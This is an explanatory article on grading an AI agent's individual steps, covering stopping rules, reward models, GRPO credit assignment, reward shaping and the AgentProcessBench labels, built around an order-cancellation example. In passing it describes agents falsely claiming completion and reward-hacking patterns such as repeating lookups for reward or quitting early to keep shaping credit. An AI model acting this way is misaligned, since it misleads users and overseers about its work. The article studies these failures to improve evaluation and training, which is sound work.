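# Judging whether an agent's next step advances the user's goal

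## How a tool-using agent takes steps and ends its run

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop. It receives a request from a user, calls a tool such as a search engine or a company database, reads what the tool returns, and chooses what to do next. An agent may take a few actions or hundreds before it answers, and any of them can help, waste time or do damage, so there is more to check than in a chatbot's single reply. Developers want to judge each action so that they can pick the best of several possible actions while an agent is working, and so that they can train agents to act better.

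It is hard to judge whether a step advances the user's goal. A search that finds nothing may still rule something out, and an agent can finish most of a task but leave the user no better off. In every run, the agent must also decide when to stop, and it can stop too soon or too late.

### The loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop its usual form. The model writes a thought, which is a line of free text about what to do, and then an action, and the environment returns an observation. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it joins the user's request (the query) and the earlier actions and observations in the history that the model reads next. The model chooses each action only from that history. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same scheme to more than 16,000 real web services, where each action consisted of a thought, the name of the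 service to call, and the parameters to send.

A step is one action together with its reasoning, and a trajectory is the full sequence of steps and observations. Suppose a customer writes, "Has order 4471 shipped? If not, cancel it." The agent has four tools: `find_order`, `get_shipment`, `cancel_order` and `finish`. Here are three ways the run could go, with each observation after the colon.

| Step | Complete run | Finishes too early | Finishes too late |
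|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_order(4471)`: status open | same | same |
| 2 | `get_shipment(4471)`: parcel still in the warehouse | same | same |
| 3 | `cancel_order(4471)`: order cancelled | `finish("Order 4471 has not shipped.")` | `cancel_order(4471)`: order cancelled |
| 4 | `finish("Order 4471 had not shipped. I have cancelled it.")` | | `find_order(4471)`: status cancelled |
| 5 | | | `get_shipment(4471)`: no active shipment |
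| 6 | | | `find_order(4471)`: status cancelled |
| 7 | | | `finish("Order 4471 had not shipped. I have cancelled it.")` |

In the early run, everything the agent tells the customer is true, but it answers the question and ignores the instruction. This is premature termination, in which the run ends while a useful step remains. If the shipment record had shown a delivery on Tuesday, finishing at step 3 would have been right, so a grader needs the query and the observations to judge a finish action. It would be worse if the agent stopped at step 3 and told the customer that it had cancelled the order. That would be false success, a claim of completion that the order database contradicts.

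The late run is an example of missing termination, though where the waste begins is debatable. Step 4 is defensible, since a careful clerk might also check that the cancellation went through, but steps 5 and 6 add nothing.

### What a grader sees

A grader may be a person, a trained scoring model or a general language model with grading instructions. Its conclusions about `cancel_order(4471)` depend on how much of the run it can see. Before the call is made, the grader has the query, the first two steps and the proposed action, and can judge whether the action follows from the information the agent has. Once the call returns, the grader also has the result, which might be a confirmation or an error. After the run ends, it has every step and the final outcome.

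Much of the published work grades steps after the run has ended. *StepTool* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a method for training agents with step rewards, gave GPT-4 the query, all the intermediate steps and the final answer before asking it to rate each step's contribution. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise gave its graders the task description and the whole trajectory. Hindsight makes the grades better informed, but it shifts the question from whether a step was a good choice at the time to whether it turned out to be useful. A lookup that hits a broken server may have been a sensible choice even though it contributed nothing to the run. A scorer trained on hindsight grades lacks some of the information behind them when it has to choose among actions that haven't been executed yet.

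### Ways to end a run

In ReAct, the agent ends its run by writing a `finish` action that contains the answer. Yao and colleagues also limited runs to seven steps on one set of questions and five on another, after which a different method took over. They found that more steps did not help, and only 0.84% and 1.33% of the runs that reached a correct answer, respectively, had used the full allowance. That result comes from one 2022 model with three simple Wikipedia actions. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents whose runs grow to tens or hundreds of tool calls, where a limit of seven would cut off real work.

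Qin and colleagues gave their agent two functions for ending its run. "Finish with Final Answer" returns the answer to the user's request, and "Finish by Giving Up" is for cases where repeated attempts have shown that the available services cannot do the job. The second function matters for grading because it makes an honest failure a legitimate ending, whereas an agent that can only end with an answer has to invent one or keep going. If every `cancel_order` call on order 4471 failed for lack of permission, the best step left would be to stop and tell the customer so.

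Many systems have no finish function. Instead, the surrounding software ends the run when the model's latest reply contains no tool call. In other systems, the software follows a different rule, such as stopping when the state of the task meets a set condition or after a maximum number of rounds.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tests how well models report their own progress. It also surveys which of these signals seventeen agent frameworks use. In thirteen of them, the decision depends on something the model generates. The table groups the paper's records by signal and classifies LangGraph, which supports two arrangements, by its ready-made agent.

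| What ends the run | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| A reply without a tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangGraph, LangChain, Vercel AI SDK, Agno |
| A call to a special finishing tool | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT (classic version) |
| A fixed phrase in the model's text | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| A model signal that the documentation does not specify | MetaGPT, Mastra |
| A state, condition or counter in the software | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify, Semantic Kernel |
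| No documented rule for normal completion | CrewAI |

Wang and colleagues picked the frameworks by hand to cover the field, so thirteen out of seventeen is not an estimate for agents in general. Defaults also change. They also read the source code of five systems that ship inside products for voice, home automation and coding, and all five check whether there is a tool call. Several frameworks and products add a hard limit as a backstop. The limit is 10 rounds of tool calls in Home Assistant, 20 steps by default in the Vercel kit, and 500 in the coding agent OpenHands. Reaching the limit does not show whether the agent has done the task.

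Under the missing-tool-call rule, any message the model writes without a tool call ends the run, even if the work is unfinished. Suppose the agent handling order 4471 writes "The parcel is still in the warehouse, so I will cancel the order now" and attaches no tool call. The software treats the run as finished, though a human reader would see that the agent still has to cancel the order. OpenHands also records such a run under the status "finished", even though its code has a separate status for runs that are stuck. Anyone who grades endings from logs therefore needs to know which rule produced them.

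### Checking the outcome

Four benchmarks recur in the research on step quality, and Fan and colleagues drew their trajectories from all of them. HotpotQA consists of questions whose answers require combining two or more Wikipedia passages. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions for a general assistant that call for skills such as web browsing and file reading, each with one short answer that a program can check. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model calls the right functions over several rounds of a task. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the agent acts as a customer-service worker helping a simulated customer, who can also operate a phone in the telecom tasks. Telecom runs are scored by the final state of the environment.

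Checking an agent's answer and checking the state it leaves behind can give opposite results for the same run. A checker that reads only the text of the early run on order 4471 would find a correct statement about shipping and miss that the order is still open in the database when it should be closed.

The rule for ending a run can also affect how long failed runs last. Fan and colleagues found that failed runs were longer than successful ones on HotpotQA, GAIA and τ²-bench; on GAIA they averaged 7.8 steps against 4.0. On BFCL, failed runs were shorter, averaging 9.6 steps against 11.5. Fan and colleagues explain that BFCL ends a round as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool, so an agent that goes wrong often can't take many more steps. They did not test this by changing the rule, but it fits the way the benchmark works. Because failed runs are longer on some benchmarks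 and shorter on others, run length alone is a poor sign of trouble.

### Outcome and process reward models

When no program can check the result, or when developers want a grade before the run ends, they train a model to do the grading. An outcome reward model scores a final answer or a whole trajectory, while a process reward model scores individual steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version of the process reward model, which takes the problem and the solution so far and returns a number between 0 and 1. Another version first writes a critique of the step and then derives the number from it. For the early run on order 4471, an outcome reward model might return a single low score. A good process reward model would return two high scores and then a low one for `finish`, so the developer could see where the run went wrong.

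Zheng and colleagues sort the uses of such scores into two groups. The first is choosing among candidates while the agent is working. The simplest method, best-of-N, samples N candidates, scores each one, and keeps the one with the highest score. The candidates can be complete runs or single next actions. For complete runs, a process reward model needs an extra rule to combine its step scores into one, such as taking the average or the lowest. An average can hide a single disastrous step among many good ones.

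Best-of-N came into wide use on mathematics problems, where a discarded attempt uses only computing time. An agent, by contrast, can't run `cancel_order` five times on a live order and then keep the attempt that looks best. Developers have to run the attempts in a copy of the environment or score proposed actions before executing any of them. Scoring before execution means judging an action without seeing its result.

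The second use is training. Here the score becomes a reward, and the training procedure makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely in future. The procedure that appears most often in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). As *VeriGate* (2026) sets it out, the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt receives a reward, commonly 1 for success and 0 for failure. The procedure then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

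advantage of a run = (its reward − group average) / group standard deviation

GRPO makes attempts that did better than the others in their group more likely, and the rest less likely. Because it compares attempts within a group, it doesn't need a separate model to predict how well a run will go. But in its plain form, it gives every step in a run the same advantage.

### Why a final score cannot single out the useful step

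For example, a training group might contain four attempts at order 4471, with reward 1 if the database ends in the right state and 0 otherwise. Three are the runs in the table. In the fourth, the agent makes the same two lookups and then cancels order 4417 by mistake. The complete run and the late run both earn 1, and the other two earn 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each run that earned 1 and −1 for each run that earned 0.

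The pointless checks in the late run receive +1, the same as the cancellation itself. The same shipment lookup receives −1 in the early run and +1 in the complete run. If all four attempts had stopped too early, every reward would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the group, a weakness that *My FAULT* (2026) also points out.

Over many groups, though, steps that help should turn up more often in successful runs, and the errors should average out. To some degree they do, or training on outcomes alone would never work. Tao and colleagues argue that the averaging gets worse as runs get longer, because dozens of decisions then share one noisy number.

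In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much credit training misassigns. They took a search agent being trained with GRPO and marked the point in each run where a search result first contained the correct answer. Of the text the agent had written in searches up to that point, 38–51% belonged to runs that ended in a wrong answer, so training made that text less likely along with the answer. Of the text that training made more likely, 33–40% was either redundant searching after the answer had appeared or part of a run that got the answer right without ever retrieving it. Matching text is a rough test of usefulness, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because a search can come before the first match and still have contributed nothing.

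Human grading supports the same conclusion without relying on text matching. Annotators judged 64.3% of the steps correct and effective in the failed BFCL runs that Fan and colleagues collected, so treating every step in those runs as a mistake would mislabel most of them. The figure was 47.3% for failed τ²-bench runs and lowest for failed HotpotQA runs, at about a quarter. Successful runs also contained bad steps, from 3.8% on BFCL to 14.0% on HotpotQA.

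## What theory says it means for a step to advance a goal

In the example group of four attempts at order 4471, training gave a pointless check the same credit as the cancellation. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning from rewards, has a more precise way to credit a step, which is to compare the chance of success just after the agent chooses it with the chance just before. The result depends on which agent takes the remaining steps, and careless versions of the calculation count bad results against good decisions.

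### Value, action value and advantage

The definitions start from the state, s, which here means the query and the history so far, since that is everything the agent can read when it chooses its next step.

- The value V(s) is the expected final success if a given agent continues from s.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the expected final success if that agent first takes action a and then continues as usual.
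- The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better a is than what the same agent would do on average at that point.

If a run counts as either a success (1) or a failure (0), V and Q are just probabilities.

Suppose that 60% of orders like 4471 have not shipped. The agent can guess, which means cancelling without checking, and it will be right 60% of the time. Or it can look up the shipment first, which leads to success 95% of the time, with the rest lost to stale records and later slips. An agent that looks half the time has

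V = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775

so looking has an advantage of 0.95 − 0.775 = +0.175, and guessing has an advantage of 0.60 − 0.775 = −0.175. Weighted by how often the agent takes each action, its advantages always average to zero, because V is itself the average of Q.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason not to score steps by Q alone, which is that an absolute score mixes the quality of an action with the difficulty of the situation. A clumsy step in an easy task might have a Q of 0.9, and an excellent step in a nearly hopeless one a Q of 0.2. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) shows how this misleads a search that keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions. In its example, the search keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position and drops a step that raises the chance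 by 0.20 from a weaker one.

None of these quantities measures how closely the current state resembles the goal. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a reward model for agents, gives the example of an agent that has to post a comment on a web page. Going to the login page takes the agent away from that page, but it can't post without logging in, so the detour raises its chance of success.

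Nobody knows V or Q, so developers estimate them. The direct method is to restart the agent many times from the same point and count the successes. With 16 restarts and a true value of 0.775, the standard error is about 0.10, which is more than half the advantage of looking. Like best-of-N, this method is also hard to use when the agent's actions can't be undone.

### The agent that continues the run

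Now suppose training has worked, and the agent always looks. Its value is 0.95, and the advantage of guessing is −0.35. Looking helps the customer as much as before, but its advantage is zero because it is no better than what this agent already does.

The agent's later behavior affects Q as well as the baseline. If an agent makes the lookup but cancels the order whatever the record shows, Q(look) is 0.60, the same as for guessing, so the lookup adds nothing. A step's advantage therefore depends on which agent takes it and how that agent will continue the run.

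Setlur and colleagues propose measuring progress under a second agent, called the prover, rather than under the agent in training. They argue that using the trained agent's own advantages as an extra reward adds nothing, because standard training on outcomes already pushes in that direction. But the prover has to be of middling strength. No step changes the chances of a very weak prover, which fails from everywhere, or of a very strong one, which succeeds from nearly everywhere. Under a very strong prover, a line that merely restates the question therefore looks as good as a real advance.

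Their favoured provers are best-of-K versions of the agent being trained, which make K attempts and succeed if any attempt does. If one attempt succeeds with probability Q, then K attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. If a step raises the single-attempt chance from 0.1 to 0.2, a prover with K = 4 improves from 0.34 to 0.59, which is a larger gain than the single attempt's. With K = 32, the prover improves only from 0.97 to 0.999, so the step makes little difference to its chance of success.

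The experiments roughly fit this account. Setlur and colleagues trained Google's Gemma models on mathematics problems, and for the smallest model, K = 4 guided the search better than K = 2 or K = 32. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, gained more from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from serving as its own prover. Search that combined Q with the prover's advantage was over 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to pick among finished solutions. When an agent uses tools, though, even a very strong prover should be able to tell some steps apart, because no amount of skill can restore deleted records.

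*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) seems at first to disagree about provers. It proves that the advantage function of *any* agent is a valid step reward, meaning that the behaviour that maximises it also maximises real success. The proof rests on a known identity, which states that when a reference agent's advantages are added up along a new agent's runs, the expected total equals the new agent's success rate minus the reference's. The reference's success rate is constant, so maximising the total also maximises the new agent's success rate. In the order example, the half-looking reference has a success rate of 0.775 and an agent that always looks has a success rate of 0.95, so the expected total is 0.175.

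The two results are compatible, since one concerns where training ends up and the other how quickly it gets there. Scores of 0 for looking and −0.35 for guessing still rank looking higher. But if most scores are close to zero, small errors in estimating them can exceed the differences between them. Jia and colleagues' guarantee also weakens as the estimation error grows and as runs get longer.

They also prove that Q is not safe as a step reward. In their counterexample, the agent that collects the most Q has a success score at least 1/3 below the best achievable, on a scale from 0 to 1. In runs of variable length, repeated steps could cause this. If every lookup with a Q of 0.95 receives a reward of 0.95, an agent can keep collecting reward by repeating the lookup, whereas the advantage of a harmless repeat is about zero.

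Jia and colleagues' main theorem shows that learning from outcomes alone is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the length of the run, provided the training data cover the situations that a better agent would reach. So they don't conclude that developers need step rewards. But the polynomial factors may matter a good deal for agents. One of the paper's error bounds grows with length to the power 1.5, so going from 10 steps to 100 makes it about 32 times looser.

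### What information is worth

A lookup does not change the order database, so its only value is in helping the agent make a better decision afterward. In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard described how to calculate this value. The value of information is the expected success when the agent chooses with the information, minus the expected success when it chooses without it. For the shipment record, that is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, and even a perfect record could add no more than 0.40.

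Information that can't change what the agent does is worth nothing, however relevant it looks. The customer's loyalty tier doesn't affect whether to cancel, so fetching it does not advance the goal. If the agent already knew that 99% of such orders were unshipped, a perfect lookup would add at most 0.01.

Confidence is a poor guide here. Before the lookup, the agent puts the chance that the order is unshipped at 0.6. If the record is reliable, that belief goes to 1 in 60% of cases and to 0 in the other 40%, and the average is still 0.6. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which treats the question of when an agent should hand a problem over, makes the general point that waiting for evidence does not raise the expected belief and can still improve the decision. A grader that rewarded steps for making the agent surer of its current plan would mark down exactly those lookups that prevent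 a wrongful cancellation. (Information-gain rewards measure something else, namely confidence in the *correct* answer.)

Counting only success and failure also ignores how bad each failure is. Cancelling a parcel that is already on its way may be much worse than leaving an order open. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, therefore measure outcomes by utility, which scores some failures as worse than others. They decide when an agent should interrupt the user with a question by weighing the expected gain in utility against the burden on the user. Across a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 utility points where the burden of each question was set high.

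### When to stop

If each call carries a penalty, a stopping rule follows. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives a version from the theory of rational metareasoning, which treats thinking as a series of choices that each carry a penalty. The value of one more computation is the expected improvement in the decision, assuming the agent continues optimally, minus the penalties for that computation and any that follow. The agent stops and acts when no computation has positive value. Similarly, a tool-using agent should finish when no available step is expected to raise success by more than the step's penalty.

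Written out, let S(s) be the chance of success if the agent finishes now, c the cost of a call, and W(s) the best result it can expect after costs. Then

W(s) = the larger of S(s) and the best, over available steps, of [expected W(s′) − c]

where s′ is the state after the step. The agent should finish when S(s) is at least as large as the second term.

If each call carries a penalty of 0.02, it is worth making only if it raises the chance of success by at least two percentage points. Looking up the shipment raises it by 35 points, so the agent should do that. If a further check on the carrier's website would raise the chance only from 95% to 96%, the agent should skip it and act on what it knows.

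The rule also determines whether each run in the earlier example ended at the right point. The early run stops too soon, because finishing at step 3 has no chance of fulfilling the request, while one more call, at a penalty of 0.02, would almost certainly fulfill it. In the late run, steps 5 and 6 can't raise the chance of success, so each wastes 0.02. Step 4, the debatable one, is worthwhile only if more than one cancellation in fifty fails silently and the agent could then fix it. If the agent has no permission to cancel anything, it should finish even though its chance of success is zero.

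That last case matters for reward models because a low probability of success doesn't determine whether an agent should keep working or give up. To judge a finish action, the model has to estimate both what the agent gets by stopping now and the best it could expect from going on.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, found support for this in a neighbouring problem, which is how many tools from a ranked list to give an agent before it starts. They show that the choice between stopping and adding just one more tool depends on how likely that tool is to complete the set, relative to the penalty for adding it. Knowing exactly how likely the current set is to suffice doesn't settle whether to add another. They trained one model on the difference in value between stopping and the best continuation, and another to predict whether the current set was enough and stop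 above a threshold. On retail customer-service tasks, the first model did better in all ten settings, clearly so in nine. In live runs it gave the agent 4.4 tools on average instead of 7, with comparable success. Their result depends on the size of the penalty, which somebody has to choose. When the penalty was smaller, a well-tuned threshold on score per unit of penalty did about as well.

A rule that looks only one step ahead can miss the value of calls that help only in combination. Suppose `get_shipment` accepted only a shipment number, which the agent had to get from `find_order`. The first call alone costs 0.02 and adds nothing, so an agent following this rule would stop and guess, even though the two calls together cost 0.04 and add 0.35. *Selecting Computations* (2012) explains that the one-step rule tends to stop too early because changing a decision often takes more than one computation.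 It also proves that whenever the one-step rule favors continuing, the optimal policy continues too. A single step with a positive net gain is therefore enough for a grader to conclude that finishing was premature, but the lack of one does not show that finishing was right.

### Good decisions with bad results

Advantage quantifies the earlier case of a sensible lookup that hits a broken server. Suppose the shipment server answers nine times in ten. The half-looking agent then succeeds with probability 0.98 if the server answers and 0.68 if it fails, which averages to 0.95, as before. When the server fails, the agent's value drops by 0.095, from 0.775 before the lookup to 0.68 after it, even though looking was the better choice.

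Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, separate the two parts. Skill is the action's advantage, here +0.175. Luck is the value of the state that followed minus the value expected after that action, here 0.68 − 0.95 = −0.27. The two sum to −0.095. Pan and Schölkopf prove that the final result of any run equals the value at the start plus the advantages of all the agent's actions and all the luck (with later terms discounted if the developer discounts later rewards). Luck averages to zero over many runs, but in a single run it can easily outweigh skill.

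A common shortcut loses this distinction. Setlur and colleagues compute the advantage of a step as the change in action value from the previous step to this one:

A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

This is right only if the current value, V(s_t), equals the previous action value. If no reward arrives in between, the previous action value is the *average* of V over all the states that might have followed. The two are then guaranteed to match when only one state could have followed, which is what "deterministic transitions" means. Transitions in a written proof are deterministic because the next state is the text so far with one more line added.

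The shortcut generally fails with tools. Suppose the agent retries after the server error, and that retrying has an action value of 0.80. Its true advantage is 0.80 − 0.68 = +0.12, but the shortcut gives 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15, which counts the server's error against the retry. Xi and colleagues applied the shortcut to agents by assuming deterministic transitions, which some environments do have. Even there it can fail, because the history the agent reads may not determine what it will see next. Whether order 4471 has shipped is already fixed, for example, but the agent can't tell from the history what the record will show.

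Oh and colleagues avoid the shortcut. They divide the probability a model gives an action after reinforcement learning by the probability it gave before, and prove that the logarithm of this ratio, times a constant, equals the advantage, even when observations are unpredictable. The proof assumes that training reached its exact optimum, which real training does not do. The advantage also depends on the reward the developer used in training, which may not match what the user wants.

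### Adding step rewards without changing the goal

Developers who train agents often add rewards for progress because success at the end is rare, but these rewards can encourage the wrong behaviour. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point. An agent that earned 0.1 for every successful tool call would have a similar incentive to keep fetching the shipment record forever.

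Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of extra reward that avoids this. Give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each move from s to s′ add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount on later rewards. Their theorem is that the best policies with the extra reward are exactly the best policies without it. Riding towards the goal earns credit, and riding back returns it.

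The proof for a run of N steps is short. Discount the extra rewards and add them up:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, so no action can change it. If Φ(s_N) is zero, the extra rewards shift the total reward of every run from that state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. The potentials cancel along any path, so this holds even when observations are random.

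The condition on Φ(s_N) is easy to miss. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no real reward and a potential of 1,000. For any γ above 10/99, the extra reward makes the ending with no real reward look better. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops, including runs that hit a step limit, fixes this.

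If the potential stays in place at the end, an agent that decides when to finish can stop early and keep the credit for progress. Suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 0.6 once the agent knows the shipping status and 1 once it has cancelled the order, with γ = 1. Suppose also that cancelling works one time in five, and otherwise corrupts the record and returns the potential to 0. Counting only real success, which earns 1, trying to cancel averages 0.2 and stopping after the lookup earns 0. With the potential left in place, stopping earns 0.6, while trying earns 2 one time in five (1 for success and 1 from the potential) and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.4. Training would therefore teach the agent to look up the order and quit. If the potential drops to zero at the end, finishing after the lookup cancels the 0.6, so stopping earns 0 and trying is again better, with an average of 0.2.

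The theorem allows any potential, so a bad one can still slow learning. Klassen's slides suggest using an approximation of the best policy's value as the potential. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) does something close to this, using the value of a reference agent that succeeded 65.0% of the time. The agent trained with its help reached 82.0%.

With value as the potential and γ = 1, the reward for finishing is the final success minus the value of the state where the agent stopped. At step 3 of the early run, a capable agent would nearly always have gone on to cancel order 4471, so finishing there scores close to −1. Finishing after the cancellation scores about 0, as does giving up when nothing could have worked. Redundant checks also score about 0, so catching an agent that finishes too late still requires an explicit penalty per call.

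The extra rewards have no effect in plain GRPO when γ = 1 and the potential is zero at the end. All the attempts in a group start from the same query, so the rewards shift every attempt's total by the same amount, and subtracting the group average removes them. They can help only if the training procedure credits each step separately.

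## How people label steps, and how well models reproduce the labels

Researchers can ask people who understand agents to label which steps in a run were good, instead of restarting the agent many times to estimate each step's advantage. Fan and colleagues collected such labels for the 1,000 runs in AgentProcessBench, then tested how closely 20 language models could reproduce them.

### Three labels and a rule about mistakes

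Each step gets one of three labels:

- +1, correct and effective. The step is factually right and clearly moves the task forward. It might call the right tool, read a result correctly, reduce uncertainty about the task, or catch an earlier mistake and fix it.
- 0, neutral or exploratory. The step is reasonable but makes little difference. It might hit an outside failure such as a dead link, repeat what the agent already knows, or have an effect that is hard to call good or bad.
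- −1, incorrect or harmful. The step is wrong or counterproductive. It might misread a result, invent evidence, break a policy, or repeat a failed action with no real change of approach.

Once a step gets −1, every later step that depends on the mistake also gets −1, until the agent corrects it or moves on to something the mistake doesn't affect. Without this rule, an agent that looked up the wrong person could get +1 for reading that person's biography accurately.

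The table below applies the criteria to the runs on order 4471. The last column covers a longer version of the run in which the agent cancels order 4417 by mistake. In this version, the agent then looks up 4417, sees that it is cancelled, and tells the customer that 4471 is cancelled.

| Step | Complete run | Finishes too early | Finishes too late | Cancels the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
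| 1 | `find_order`: +1 | `find_order`: +1 | `find_order`: +1 | `find_order`: +1 |
| 2 | `get_shipment`: +1 | `get_shipment`: +1 | `get_shipment`: +1 | `get_shipment`: +1 |
| 3 | `cancel_order`: +1 | `finish`: −1 | `cancel_order`: +1 | `cancel_order(4417)`: −1 |
| 4 | `finish`: +1 | | `find_order`: 0 | `find_order(4417)`: −1 |
| 5 | | | `get_shipment`: 0 | `finish`: −1 |
| 6 | | | `find_order`: 0 | |
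| 7 | | | `finish`: +1 | |

In the last column, step 4 gets −1 because the agent is checking the wrong order, even though the lookup works. If the agent had instead noticed the wrong number at step 4 and cancelled 4471, that step would have earned +1. The owner of order 4417 would still have lost an order, and only the −1 at step 3 would reflect that. The labels don't measure severity, so cancelling a stranger's order counts the same as stopping one step short.

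The two badly timed endings fit the criteria less easily. The message in the early run is true and breaks no policy, and none of the listed examples of a harmful step involves leaving work undone. It gets −1 only under a catch-all in the judges' instructions for any step that pushes the run away from success. The rule against repetition doesn't apply to the late run, because it concerns failed actions and these lookups succeeded. Under the reading in the table, the late run gets no negative label, though an annotator could defend +1 for step 4 as a sensible check or −1 for step 6 as wasted effort.

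Some of the rules are conventions. Under their instructions, judges give +1 to an opening greeting from the agent and to carrying out a specific instruction from the user, even one that departs from the overall goal. They can give 0 to a false statement that nothing later relies on. A greeting doesn't make order 4471 more likely to be cancelled, but a fixed rule keeps graders from disagreeing about how to score it. A sensible lookup that fails because the server is broken also usually gets 0, although its advantage may be positive.

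### How far the annotators agreed

Fan and colleagues took 50 tasks from each of the four benchmarks and ran five agent models on each task, from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-5. This produced the 1,000 runs, which contain 8,509 steps to label. They chose tasks whose descriptions differed as much as possible, so the tasks are varied but not a random sample of what users ask for. The annotators had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models, and they had to pass a test before labeling.

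Two annotators labelled each run separately and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Some of that agreement comes cheaply, since most steps are good and two people who usually answer +1 will often match by luck. A statistic called Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ was 0.767, which implies a chance agreement of about 53%. The annotators' agreement was about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect. They settled the remaining differences by discussion.

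Pilot studies had shown that steps in GAIA and τ²-bench runs were hard to label consistently, so Fan and colleagues gave the annotators official solutions and reference labels written by three models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet). They told the annotators to check every step for themselves. The final labels matched each model's only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign that the annotators judged the steps independently.

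The annotators clearly overruled the models often, but it's unclear how many labels they would have chosen differently without seeing the models' suggestions. In a check without the suggestions, agreement was 84.06%, about five points lower, so most labels seem not to depend on them. The suggestions may have raised agreement by helping people notice real errors, or by nudging both annotators, who saw the same suggestions, towards the same answer. The check can't distinguish between these explanations.

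*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found this kind of nudge in a pre-registered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers tagged quotes from community conversations by theme. Workers who saw a model's suggestions readily adopted them, and their labels differed significantly from those of workers who saw none. The models' measured accuracy went up when the assisted labels were used as the answer key. The effect on AgentProcessBench may well be smaller, because tagging themes is more subjective than checking a tool call and crowdworkers are not trained experts.

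The reference labels could still bias the comparison between judges, because DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, which supplied them, are both among the 20 models tested. But the top scorer is from Google's Gemini family, which supplied no reference labels, so this bias probably doesn't explain its lead.

Step quality also seems harder to agree on than success. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares an automatic grader with human labels on 106 runs of a web-browsing agent. Two people judged each run, first without the grader's verdict and then with it. Agreement was consistently lower on how well the agent had worked than on whether it had succeeded, which the paper says is because judging the process is more subjective.

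### Twenty judge models

Each judge had to label every step in all 1,000 runs. Fan and colleagues scored the judges in two ways. Step accuracy is the share of all steps on which the judge's label matches the human label. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge puts the first −1 on the same step as the humans, or correctly assigns no −1.

The table shows a selection of the judges. "Thinking" marks versions that reason at length before answering.

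| Judge | Step accuracy (%) | First-error accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, thinking | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 78.3 | 55.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking (2507 version) | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 63.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 | 40.7 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 54.4 | 42.1 |
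| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 35.3 | 37.5 |

These models date from early 2026 or before, so their exact scores are already old. Across the four benchmarks, roughly 63% of steps are +1, 32% are −1 and 5% are 0, based on the combined published figures. A judge that always answered +1 would therefore get a step accuracy of about 63%, and eight of the 20 models did worse than that. On BFCL, where about 77% of steps are +1, only three models did better than always answering +1.

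High first-error accuracy is harder to achieve, because one mislabeled step before the true error makes the whole run count as wrong. An airline run in Fan and colleagues' paper shows how much the two scores can differ. A passenger on a delayed flight says she is a Gold member. The agent confirms the delay, then offers her a $50 certificate on that basis without checking her status. It opens her record only afterwards and finds that she is a regular member. It points out the discrepancy, declines to offer more and transfers her to a human. The annotators gave −1 to the premature offer and +1 to the other seven steps.

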